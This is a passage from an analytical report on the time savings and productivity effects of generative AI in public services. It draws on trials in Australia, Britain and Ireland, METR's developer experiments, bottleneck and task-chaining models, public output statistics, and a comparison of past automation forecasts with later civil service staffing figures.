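Australia ran its government-wide trial earlier, from January to June 2024. Agencies nominated staff for the more than 5,765 Copilot licences, so this trial wasn't randomised either. Participants estimated that Copilot saved them about an hour a day on summarising information and another hour on preparing first drafts. The country's Digital Transformation Agency, which reported these figures, describes them as a likely upper bound because they assume that staff do each activity every day.

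Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) reported the result as an average saving of an hour a day per person. The survey had asked about nine activities separately. Adding up the nine averages would give more than six hours a day, which is most of the working day and obviously wrong. These savings can't be converted into a daily total without knowing how often people do each activity. As in the British social security department, the share of working time spent on each activity is missing.

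The Australian survey did let people report that Copilot had added time. For most activities, 3% or 4% said it had, and for preparing slides 7% did. Some participants read whole documents to look for invented facts, and others had to rewrite drafts heavily to suit senior officials. Only a third of participants used Copilot daily.

Use was lower still at the Australian Treasury. *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that 22% of participants used Copilot at least four or five times a week. The Australian Treasury (2025) thought that unrealistically high expectations at the start might have contributed to the low use.

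The tool can be good value even if staff use it little. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reports the ministry's estimate that a licence for a mid-level employee would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for higher-value work. That is about 0.6% of a working week, well below even the lowest British estimates. A department could sensibly buy licences that have no effect on how many staff it needs.

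### Randomised experiments

Random assignment helps with the problem of keen people volunteering, because chance decides who gets the AI. The best example among public employees is a 2025 experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, report results for 143 staff, about 7% of the workforce. Each person chose a document task or a data task, and the researchers then randomly decided who could use an AI tool built on GPT-4o.

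| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about an insurer's report | 50 minutes | 33 minutes | 17% better |
| Analysing an insurance dataset | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes | 12% worse |

Staff recorded their own times, but noting how long a task has just taken is easier than guessing how long it would have taken without AI. On the document task, the AI group did well when the answer was in one part of the report and worse when they had to combine information from several parts. Part of the gain in quality came from the wording of the questions. On some questions, up to 35% of the people without AI wrote little more than "yes" or "no" and scored low marks, while the AI tool produced fuller answers automatically.

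The data task attracted people with strong data skills, who had little to gain from help. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say they would assign the tasks at random in a future trial. About a quarter of participants also dropped out. Even so, the pattern matches the results of the observed tasks in Britain, where Copilot helped with reading and summarising but made spreadsheet work worse.

The 34% time saving on documents is large, but "GPTs are GPTs" counts a task as exposed only if AI cuts the time it takes by at least 50%. An estimate of hours based on that rule would therefore leave out the 17 minutes saved.

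The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a more general test. The institute, part of the British government, recruited 500 people through an online platform and gave them tasks based on four work activities that O\*NET lists for many occupations. It randomly chose which participants could use an early-2025 language model. The participants weren't public employees, and the tasks needed no specialist knowledge.

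Across the four tasks, people with AI scored 25% more points but weren't significantly faster. Their points per minute were 61% higher, but this measure treats each extra point as equally valuable. The results varied widely by task. For explaining information to others, AI cut the time by 42% without improving quality. For monitoring and for technical drafting, it raised quality by 22–23% without saving time. For planning and prioritising work, it had no significant effect on time or quality. The institute describes the results as preliminary because the sample was small.

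A formula based on hours saved would show no benefit for two of the four tasks, although AI clearly improved the work. A trial that measures only time can also count a fast, poor answer as a success. Both errors matter in government, where a better-reasoned decision may be worth more than a quicker one.

These experiments gave people set tasks, so they can't show how much time AI saves over a normal week. The strongest evidence on that comes from private companies. Microsoft gave Copilot to randomly chosen workers at large firms and used records from its software to see how their work changed over six months. Dillon (2025) explains in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* that the usage records can also be used to estimate the effect on people who used the tool, rather than on everyone offered it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 of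 the firms, found that users spent half an hour less a week reading email and completed documents 12% faster.

Half an hour a week is 6 minutes a day. This covers only email, so it isn't directly comparable to the 26 minutes, but email is one of the main things officials use Copilot for. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that time spent in meetings didn't change significantly and that the average participant used Copilot in only 41% of the weeks. Microsoft sells Copilot, so any bias would probably favour larger savings.

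*Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* describes a planned Australian experiment, registered in 2024, in which each public employee does four fictional policy tasks, two with AI and two without, and independent public servants grade the answers. Comparing each person's work with and without AI removes many of the differences between people that complicate the British evaluations.

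### How far people misjudge their own savings

The most direct test of whether people can tell how much time AI saves them comes from software developers. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and overestimated the time it saved by an average of 40 percentage points.

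Subtracting 40 points from the civil service results would be wrong, because the developers were experts working on code they knew well, and the gap concerns time on particular tasks, whereas the 26-minute figure covers the whole day. The experiment shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it doesn't measure how far off an official would be about the time saved on a meeting summary.

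The slowdown didn't last. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many keen users refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

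The people keenest on AI were the most likely to volunteer for the government trials and answer the survey, which pushes estimates up, but they were also the most likely to stay out of METR's second experiment, which pushes its estimates down. A government that waits too long to run a randomised trial may have the same problem as METR, since staff who rely on AI won't want to give it up.

Later surveys suggest that reported gains from AI depend on what the question asks as well as who answers it. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, like the extra work in the business department's diaries.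 METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value.

METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could examine public results of their work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. But METR knows of only one study, its own from early 2025, that has compared survey answers with an experiment on the same people using the same measure. Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are more recent, so better AI explains some of the difference.

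### Comparing minutes with exposure

The table converts the main results into shares of a 7.4-hour day. The Danish figure comes from a 2024 study of eleven occupations, which *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites. All of the figures rely on what workers reported.

| Evidence | Minutes a day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| British cross-government trial, survey respondents | 26 | 5.9% |
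| The same, if non-respondents saved nothing | 9 | 2.1% |
| Department for Work and Pensions, headline figure | 19 | 4.3% |
| Department for Business and Trade, corrected diaries | About 25 | About 5.6% |
| Danish chatbot users | 12 | 2.8% |

These are far below the Alan Turing Institute's 41% and the Tony Blair Institute's one-fifth, but the three kinds of figure measure different things. If AI halves the time taken by the 41% of work that it could support, the potential saving is 20.5%. With the adoption rate and checking allowance from the first benefits office example (40% adoption, and 30% of the saving lost to checking), the net saving is:

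**41% × 50% × 40% × 70% = 5.7%**

That is almost exactly what respondents in the cross-government trial reported, so their 26 minutes are consistent with the exposure estimate but don't confirm it. The time saved would be the same if only 20.5% of time were exposed and staff used AI for 80% of that work. To distinguish between these cases, an analyst would need to know how much of the suitable work staff did with Copilot, which a survey of total minutes saved doesn't measure.

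The one-fifth estimate is harder to compare, because it assumes full use of AI, including robots and specialised systems. The British trials tested one early office assistant for three to six months. Staff were still learning to use it, and Christmas interrupted the larger trial. Copilot agents, which can draw on an organisation's own data, became available partway through, but the evaluation did not cover them.

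AI has also changed a great deal since the 2024 trials. Its results on freelance projects have improved sharply, and the developers in METR's experiments went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up in less than a year. Treating the 2024 trials as an upper limit on time savings in 2030 would be the same mistake as still relying on GPT-4's exposure scores.

The trials are much better evidence about the near term. A department that had budgeted for a saving of one-fifth in 2025 just by giving Copilot to its office staff would have overestimated the saving by a factor of more than three, even if respondents had judged their savings correctly and non-respondents had saved just as much.

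## Turning saved time into better public services

When a caseworker saves an hour, claimants benefit only if the office then decides more claims, decides them sooner or makes fewer mistakes. In the worked example, AI saved the benefits office 11.8% of its hours. If caseworkers spend all of that time on claims and nothing else limits the flow, output rises by:

**1 ÷ (1 − 0.118) − 1 = 13.4%**

An office that used to decide 1,000 claims a week would decide 1,134. But if every claim needs a report from an outside medical assessor who can complete only 1,000 a week, the office would still decide 1,000, even though the saving in hours is the same.

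Most offices fall somewhere in between. If only 600 of the 1,000 weekly claims need a report, caseworkers can spend the time they save on claims that don't need one and decide 534 of them a week instead of 400, provided enough are waiting. The office then decides 13% more claims in total, but people whose claims need a report wait as long as before.

### The slowest step

In management theory, a bottleneck is the step that holds up a whole process, and extra effort anywhere else adds little output. *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) applies this idea to public services. For example, a shortage of detectives limits how many cases reach court, however quickly other police staff work.

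Bottlenecks also change. If AI later allows the medical assessor to complete 1,200 reports a week, the office's own capacity of 1,134 becomes the limit. The hours caseworkers save, which had led to no extra decisions, then allow 134 more a week. A trial that found no effect on output could therefore have tested a useful tool too early.

Faster work at one step can slow down a later one. Hoskins gives the hypothetical example of a police force that uses AI to write witness statements. Officers save time, but if the statements leave out details, prosecutors have to check them and courts have to deal with challenges. The justice system as a whole would then lose time, even though the police would report a saving.

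In Britain, often nobody can tell whether saved time has improved a public service. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025), departments lack senior officials with authority over a whole service, so managers concentrate on its separate parts. The civil service also has no standard policy on recording staff time.

### Automating neighbouring steps together

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves in the first place. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps, all of which somebody or something has to complete. A worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI. With AI, the worker spends a time A on instructions and checking, and tries again if the result is wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected time is:

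**time for one AI step = A ÷ q**

AI can also do several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. The worker checks only the final result, but every step has to succeed:

**time for a chain = A for the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)**

The table uses the paper's own example, with the times read as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Instructing and checking AI | Chance of success | Expected time with AI |
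|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Doing all three steps by hand takes 39 minutes. If each step goes to the worker or AI, whichever is faster, AI does only the third and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the worker needs about four attempts on average and each takes four minutes to check, so the total is 15.6 minutes. Letting AI do the second step saves time even though AI is worse at it than the worker, because stopping there would add work in the middle. A task-by-task calculation gives a saving of 3.6 minutes, which is about 20 minutes too low.

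The model can also predict a smaller saving than a task-by-task sum. In another of the paper's examples, AI does two steps fairly well (each takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, with 70% success) and two badly (each takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, with 30% success). If the good and bad steps alternate, AI saves nothing, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are consecutive, a single check covers both, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An analyst who classed the two good steps as exposed and halved their 16 minutes would predict an 8-minute saving in either order.

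A task-by-task sum is therefore likely to be too high for jobs where exposed tasks are scattered among work that people must do themselves, and too low where AI is reliable at several tasks in a row.

Chains also make time savings grow unevenly as AI improves. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues raise the quality of the AI from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the worker doesn't use it. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does one step, and the total time falls from 14 minutes to just over 10. Above 0.92, AI does both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes. This last small improvement saves more time than all the earlier ones combined, so a forecaster who extended a straight line from early trials would miss most of the gain.

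To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores and records of Claude usage with the order in which people do tasks. They found that AI-performed steps are adjacent more often than chance would produce. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were more dispersed. A language model had to supply the task order for O\*NET occupations, but documented business processes gave similar results. These are correlations, and they show where people use AI, not how much time they save.

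If the law requires an officer to decide a claim, AI can't read the claim, decide it and write the letter in one chain, even though these consecutive steps seem ideal for one. The officer has to check AI's reading before deciding. The model also assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking one step. That is doubtful for a benefit decision, because a caseworker can't tell from a well-written refusal letter whether AI overlooked a payslip.

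### Where social workers' saved time goes

Even if nothing holds up the flow of work, managers and staff still have to decide how to use the saved time. Some of the best evidence on this comes from social work, where AI transcription tools record conversations and draft the notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). The potential is large because social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, according to the institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026).

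Most of the social workers felt that the tools saved time and that they could decide how to use it. The time they spent checking the output ranged from a few minutes to hours, and nobody knows how much checking is enough. Social workers had caught errors ranging from gibberish around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. A quick reader could miss subtler faults, such as a summary that consistently describes men and women differently. A council that assigned the saved time to other work before staff had checked the output would put families at risk.

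Managers may also use the saved time to increase caseloads. Parker (2026) writes in *Measuring up* that some implied they might. A hypothetical social worker has 16 families and a 37-hour week, and spends 7.4 of those hours with the families, or 28 minutes each. A tool saves two hours a week, after time spent checking its output. If the families get all of that time, each gets 35 minutes. If the manager raises the caseload instead, the social worker can take on about one more family, and each still gets 28 minutes.

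Either choice could be right. A family on a waiting list may need the help more than the other 16 need seven extra minutes. But Parker warns that larger caseloads could drive people out of the profession, which could leave productivity lower than before.

The interviews can't show which outcome is more common, because the sample was small and the tools were new. Councils' own evaluations don't show this either, because they focus more on efficiency than on results for the people in care. Evidence is also limited for the courts and police. *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes dozens of AI tools already in use, only seven of which have a published evaluation.

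### Extra work from citizens' own AI

Citizens can use AI too, which makes claims, complaints and appeals much easier to write. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for surges in demand that strained a service and that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 countries. In 87% of them, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

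Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. A few letters were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning had improved.

Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester, England. Ordinary growth in demand is much smaller. Telford & Wrekin Council received 6% more freedom of information requests in a year, and Merton reported a rise of 7%. AI-written requests also take longer to answer. Staff told the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, that these requests can be long and repetitive, cover more material and make it harder to see what the person wants (*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*).

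The evidence that AI caused these increases is weaker than the evidence that they happened. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. An overstretched agency also has a reason to blame AI for its backlog. Computer Weekly points out that British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since specialised AI tools for claimants appeared in 2022, but the number of appeals also depends on how many claims the department refuses. But the search only found cases where somebody publicly blamed AI, so it will have missed cases that nobody noticed, since a short online form looks the same whether a person or an AI filled it in.

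Modest growth in demand is enough to matter. Suppose the benefits office starts with 8,000 undecided claims. It decides 1,000 a week without AI and 1,134 with it, and a new claim waits its turn:

**waiting time in weeks = undecided claims ÷ decisions a week**

The wait starts at eight weeks. The table shows the wait a year later, first with 1,050 new claims a week and then with 8% more.

| | 1,050 new claims a week | 1,134 new claims a week |
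|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10.6 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
| With AI | 3.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |

An 8% rise in claims uses up the office's entire gain in capacity, and the backlog stops shrinking. A fall in waiting time from eight weeks to seven would look to the public like a poor return on the AI, although the wait would have almost doubled without it.

Some of the extra demand comes from people who were always entitled to help but couldn't manage the forms. The Local Government Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, told Peters that AI can help people who struggle to put their concerns into words. Paying people what they are entitled to is the purpose of the service, but it adds to spending. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If AI helped 500 more people claim an average of £4,000 a year, the cost would be £2 million, more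 than the £1.38 million the office could cut from its budget in the earlier example.

Governments can discourage requests with fees, word limits or compulsory appointments. These measures work quickly but deter poor and vulnerable people most. Officials can also respond to the public's use of AI by using it themselves, as they did in a quarter of the 84 cases. In a trial that the housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, describes in *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a tool summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand. The team warns in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) that the tool doesn't replace officers' expertise and works best with quality checks.

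Council staff and their advisers disagree about how well AI can help councils handle AI-driven demand. Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology & Innovation told Peters that this demand needn't raise costs if councils use AI agents themselves. Deborah Evans, who heads the association of council lawyers, said that using AI to respond doesn't necessarily work. Both could be right about different work. Software can group 1,588 similar objections so that a planner considers each argument once, but each benefit appeal needs its own decision.

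### Measuring output without prices

Unlike a company's output, a benefit decision has no market price. Statisticians therefore long assumed that the output of a public service is worth what it costs to provide. Under this assumption, if AI lets an office decide the same claims for 10% less money, measured output falls by 10% and measured productivity doesn't change. Measured productivity would also stay the same if the office doubled its spending and decided no more claims. The UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023) describes how national accountants increasingly came to see this convention as untenable.

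The usual alternative to valuing output at cost is to count activities, such as operations or claims, and weight each type by its unit cost. This works while the service stays the same, but it failed when Universal Credit replaced six British benefits, because one case file now covered what had been several claims. Counting files could have made productivity appear to fall by more than 80%. The ONS therefore went back to valuing benefit administration at cost in 2018. This method assumes that output moves in line with inputs, so measured productivity stayed constant for years.

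The National Statistician's review, published by the UK Statistics Authority in 2025, introduced different weights for Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced. The new index values each type of claim by the average benefit paid:

**output this year = output last year × Σ(b × q this year) ÷ Σ(b × q last year)**

Here q is the number of claimants of each benefit and b is last year's average payment. Suppose that 100 people each receive two old benefits, worth £300 and £100 a month, and that each file costs £20 to run. They move to a single benefit worth £400, with a file that costs £25. Administration costs fall from £4,000 to £2,500. With cost weights, output falls by the same proportion, so productivity is flat. With benefit weights, output stays the same because the same people receive the same money, and productivity rises by 60%.

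The review also adjusts output for quality, using rates of fraud and error. It considered the speed of decisions and claimants' satisfaction but found neither ready to use. If the benefits office used its saved time to cut waits from eight weeks to three, that would not count as an improvement in quality. However, the UK Statistics Authority lists timeliness among the quality adjustments for courts.

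UK statisticians still value the output of policing, immigration and defence at cost, according to the UK Statistics Authority's summary of the review. This makes measured productivity growth in these services zero by definition, so no AI tool can raise it.

National totals are too coarse to show the effect of AI in one service. The ONS estimates that productivity across all public services grew by 0.3% in the year to June 2026, and it has revised growth for 2025 from 0.9% to 0.5%. Benefit administration accounts for about 1.7% of the spending this estimate covers. A 13.4% productivity gain across all benefit administration would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to national growth, about half the size of the 2025 revision.

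### Indicators of state capacity

A forecast for a particular service can use more direct measures of whether the government is carrying out its decisions. In *Measuring up*, Parker recommends tracking service quality, errors, fair access and institutional capacity as well as time. For a benefits system, five indicators cover most of these.

| Indicator | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
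| Waiting time | Weeks from application to decision, for the typical claim and the slowest tenth | Quick refusals shorten it |
| Backlog | Undecided claims, also expressed as weeks of work | It falls if people give up applying |
| Error rate | Share of benefit spending paid wrongly, including underpayments | Fraud can hide changes in officials' accuracy |
| Decisions overturned | Successful appeals as a share of appeals and of all decisions | It depends on who appeals |
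| Take-up | Share of eligible people who receive the benefit | Nobody has a complete list of eligible people |

The error rate needs to be broken down by cause. Britain overpaid an estimated 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024–25, or £9.5 billion, according to official figures in Tax Research UK's *Why does the government tackle benefit fraud and ignore tax cheats?* (2025). Fraud accounted for £6.5 billion, claimants' mistakes for £1.9 billion and officials' mistakes for £1.0 billion. An AI tool that halved officials' mistakes would lower the overall overpayment rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, and a small rise in fraud could cancel out that gain.

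Appeals are the hardest to interpret once citizens use AI. Suppose the office makes 50,000 decisions a year and claimants win 500 of 1,000 appeals. After AI makes appealing easier, they win 650 of 1,600. Decision-making now looks better judged by the appeal success rate, which has fallen from 50% to 41%, but worse judged by the share of all decisions overturned, which has risen from 1% to 1.3%. The office may have been just as accurate in both years, with more people now challenging mistakes they used to accept. To find out, experts would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed.

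Several of these indicators can also improve in ways that harm claimants, so a forecast should pair them. A target for shorter waits is of little use without one for errors, and a smaller backlog is an improvement only if take-up hasn't dropped.

### Services that were too costly to offer

Exposure estimates start from the work people do now, so they leave out work that a government would do if it cost less. Hoskins counts new types of service as a separate way for AI to raise productivity, alongside streamlining existing services.

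The benefits office could, for instance, check every year whether each of its 50,000 claimants is missing out on another benefit. At ten minutes a check, this would take more than 8,000 hours and cost about £167,000 in pay, so the office doesn't do it. If AI did most of the work and a caseworker spent one minute on each case, the pay would be about £17,000. The office would save no hours, since it would be doing an extra task, but more people would get the money they are entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could provide some services without waiting for an application, which would spare citizens and officials the paperwork.

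Cheap preventive services are easy to undervalue even after they exist. Imagine that AI sends a message, at a cost of 50p, to each applicant whose evidence is incomplete, and that one message in 20 prevents an appeal that would have cost £500. An index with cost weights values the message at 50p. For preventive services, the National Statistician's review proposes using the expected cost avoided instead (UK Statistics Authority):

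**value of the message = 5% × £500 = £25**

The review would allow this only where good evidence shows how often the cheaper service prevents the more expensive one. The office can't have that evidence for a message it has never sent, so it would first have to send the message to some applicants and compare their appeals with everyone else's.

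## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Analysts have been forecasting the effect of automation on public employees for about ten years, long enough to compare some of their estimates with official figures. The comparison is fair only if the forecast was specific enough to be wrong. A claim that software "could" do a clerk's job, with no date or adoption rate, is almost impossible to disprove, because it may remain true even if the clerk is still at work 20 years later.

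A specific forecast can be right about which jobs change most, how much they change, or when, without being right about all three. Suppose an analyst tells the benefits office that by 2028 AI will save 40% of the time spent on letters, 20% of the time spent reading claims and 10% of the time spent on calls. In 2028 the office measures savings of 8%, 4% and 2%. The analyst ranked the tasks correctly but overestimated every saving fivefold. If the savings reach 40%, 20% and 10% in 2033, the forecast was right about their size but five years early. A manager could have relied on it throughout to decide where to try AI first, but a finance ministry that used it to cut the 2028 budget would have been short of money for years.

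A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple assumption, such as no change. If it isn't, planners would have done at least as well using the assumption.

### What three forecasts committed to

Deloitte's *The State of the State 2016-17* (2016), the consultancy's annual review of the public sector, gave the largest British estimate. It used data from Frey and Osborne to suggest that automation could remove 861,000 public sector jobs by 2030 and save £17 billion a year in wages compared with 2015. The press release, *Automation set to transform public services* (2016), changed this to "up to" 861,000 jobs, or 16% of the workforce, so any smaller number, including zero, would be consistent with the forecast.

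Hitchcock, Laycock and Sundorph (2017) estimated in *Work in progress*, a report for the British think tank Reform, that technology could replace 248,860 administrative posts over the next 10 to 15 years. Viechnicki and Eggers estimated in a Deloitte study the same year, *How much time and money can AI save government?*, that AI could save the US federal government up to 1.2 billion working hours a year.

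| Forecast | Amount | Due | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, British public sector | 861,000 jobs | 2030 | Whether new jobs would replace the lost ones |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, British administrators | 248,860 posts | 2027 to 2032 | How quickly managers would act |
| Viechnicki and Eggers, US federal government | 1.2 billion hours a year | 2022 to 2024 | How much investment the saving would take |

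The three forecasts aren't independent. Both British ones multiply staff numbers by Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and the American one uses their list of skills that are hard for machines. Reform and Deloitte also produced *The State of the State* together. Both expected huge losses of administrative jobs, but their agreement adds little evidence because they relied on the same judgements.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities concern only what machines could do by roughly 2033. Given how much office work AI can do in 2026, they may turn out to be right about many clerical jobs. Deloitte and Reform went further by turning these probabilities into numbers of posts, which also depend on managers' decisions.

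### British jobs since 2016

When Deloitte made its forecast, the British public sector employed 5.3 million people, or 16.8% of everyone in work. By June 2026 it employed 6.21 million, or 18.0%, according to ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). The two totals may not be strictly comparable, because statisticians sometimes move whole organisations into the public sector, as they did with the rail company Network Rail, but the workforce has clearly not shrunk.

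This doesn't refute the forecast, because Deloitte never said that the total would fall. Automation can remove jobs in one place while employment grows elsewhere. Viechnicki and Eggers give the example of the US Geological Survey, which ended up with a tenth of its peak number of cartographers after switching from paper to digital maps. Yet the number of cartographers and related specialists across all levels of American government rose from 2,140 in 1999 to 5,240 in 2015, partly because planners found more uses for maps.

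Part of Deloitte's forecast is easier to check because it names a group, a starting point and an end date. Public Finance's *Masses of public sector jobs ‘could be lost to automation’* (2016) reports Deloitte's forecast that about 4,000 administrative posts would be left by 2030, down from 87,000 in 2015 and 99,000 in 2001. Deloitte's chart shows that these are local government posts. The number had fallen by 12,000 in 14 years, and Deloitte expected it to fall by 83,000 in the next 15, more than six times as fast. Losing 83,000 of 87,000 posts is a cut of 95%, close to the 96% probability that Frey and Osborne gave for office clerks. Deloitte seems to have treated the probability that machines could do a job as the share of jobs that would disappear.

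Hitchcock and colleagues openly did the same for most of their total.

| Group | Staff | Multiplied by | Posts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government administrators | 137,460 | 96% | 131,962 |
| Hospital and other NHS administrators | 112,726 | 81% | 91,308 |
| Family doctors' receptionists | – | One provider's staffing ratio | 24,000 |
| Police administrators | 1,640 | 97% | 1,590 |
| Total | | | 248,860 |

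Multiplying the number of posts by the probability of automation is a mistake even if the probabilities are correct, because each one applies to the whole job. If machines can do an administrator's job, all 137,460 posts are open to automation, and if they can't, none is open to complete automation. The figure of 131,962 is an average of these two outcomes, and a manager can't use either outcome to predict how many people will leave. Hitchcock and colleagues had noted a few paragraphs earlier that automation isn't all or nothing and that leaders should look at the tasks within each job.

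The estimate for receptionists makes up almost a tenth of the headline figure. It assumes that every practice could match one pioneering provider, which had up to five clinicians for each receptionist. The provider achieved this partly by sharing back-office staff between practices, which doesn't require AI.

### Fewer junior officials, but not because of AI alone

The central government part of Reform's forecast can be compared with civil service records. In March 2025 the two most junior grades contained 131,065 people, equivalent to 118,625 full-time staff (Cabinet Office, 2025). Hitchcock and colleagues don't say whether their 2016 figure of 137,460 counts people or full-time equivalents, so the fall since then could be 5% (if people) or 14% (if full-time equivalents).

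The forecast period ends in about 2030. If the predicted losses had occurred at an even rate from 2016, about 52,600 posts would have been left in 2025. Assuming no change would have given a figure much closer to the real one.

| Method | Posts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reform's forecast, at an even rate | 52,600 |
| No change since 2016 | 137,460 |
| Actual, full-time equivalents | 118,625 |
| Actual, people | 131,065 |

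Reform's forecast may have looked cautious at the time. The junior grades were 47% smaller in 2025 than in 2010, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service grades*, which implies about 224,000 full-time staff in 2010. If Reform's figure is on the same basis, the junior grades lost about 14,000 posts a year between 2010 and 2016, while Reform forecast a loss of only 9,400 a year. Extending the earlier trend would have produced an even less accurate forecast than Reform's.

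The trend ended because its main cause was a squeeze on spending. The government had planned in 2012 to shrink the civil service to 380,000 full-time staff, and by June 2016 it had reached 384,230, as the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* records. The plan was off by about 1%, far less than any of the automation forecasts, but the government was predicting the result of its own decisions. Several later governments also promised cuts, but staff numbers rose for 23 quarters in a row after the 2016 low and reached 523,185 in June 2026, 36% above it.

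The pandemic and preparations for leaving the European Union explain part of the growth. The health department grew by 46% between late 2019 and late 2021. The largest increase since 2016 was among staff who run services, whose number rose by more than 63,000.

Brexit, the pandemic and other pressures could in principle have hidden the effects of automation. But for the even-rate version of Reform's forecast to be right, they would need to have created at least 66,000 new posts in the junior grades by 2025, to replace those that automation had removed. The growth was in more senior grades. *Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026) gives the share of civil servants in each grade.

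| Grade | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistants and officers | 37.9% | 24.5% |
| Executive officers | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| Higher and senior executive officers | 24.1% | 31.3% |
| Grades 6 and 7 | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Senior civil service | 1.2% | 1.5% |

In 2016 each civil service grade was smaller than the one below it. Reform wanted technology to make the service "diamond-shaped", with fewer people at the bottom than in the middle. It now has that shape, mainly because the middle grew. If the junior share had stayed at 37.9%, a civil service of today's size would have roughly 70,000 more junior staff.

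AI explains at most part of that difference. The Institute for Government finds clear signs of automated administrative work at the Department for Work and Pensions and at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, but considers grade inflation the major cause. As pay fell behind prices, departments promoted people early and advertised jobs at higher grades to attract and keep good staff. These promotions reduce the number of junior officers even when the officers keep doing much the same work and none of it is automated.

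The Cabinet Office data on recruitment fit this explanation. In the year to March 2025, 17,695 people joined the civil service in the junior grades, and 14,230 people in those grades left it. The number of joiners is an undercount because five organisations don't report it. Departments were clearly still hiring administrators, so promotion must explain a good deal of the fall in these grades' share of the workforce.

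Reform held up HMRC as a model of what technology could achieve. HMRC had cut its workforce from 96,000 in 2005 to 60,000 in 2015 by moving services online, and Hitchcock and colleagues calculated that it needed to lose another 11,000 administrators to become diamond-shaped. It now has over 70,000 staff, and it added 4,165 in the year to June 2026, more than any other department. It still employs fewer people than in 2010, so digital services may well have had a lasting effect. But a forecast that extended the 2005 to 2015 decline would have missed the increase.

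Reform's forecast could still come true, but only with a drastic change of policy. If departments stopped all outside recruitment to the junior grades and people kept leaving at the 2025 rate, about 60,000 administrators would remain in 2030, against a forecast of 5,500. Departments would have to promote or dismiss tens of thousands of people to reach that figure. Without such a change, the number of posts would be far above the forecast even if AI could do most of the work by then.

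### 1.2 billion hours that nobody counted

The American forecast is harder to check, although its target date came first. Viechnicki and Eggers wrote in 2017 that AI could free up to 30% of government workers' time within five to seven years, or by 2022 to 2024. They modelled three levels of investment for the federal government.

| Investment | Hours saved a year | Share of all hours | Value in salaries |
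|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 million | 2.2% | $3.3 billion |
| Medium | 634 million | 14.6% | $21.6 billion |
| High | 1.2 billion | 27.9% | $41.1 billion |

The paper described its medium scenario as realistic and its high scenario as a ceiling, but people mostly repeated the high estimate. At 2,080 working hours a year, that estimate equals about 577,000 full-time jobs.

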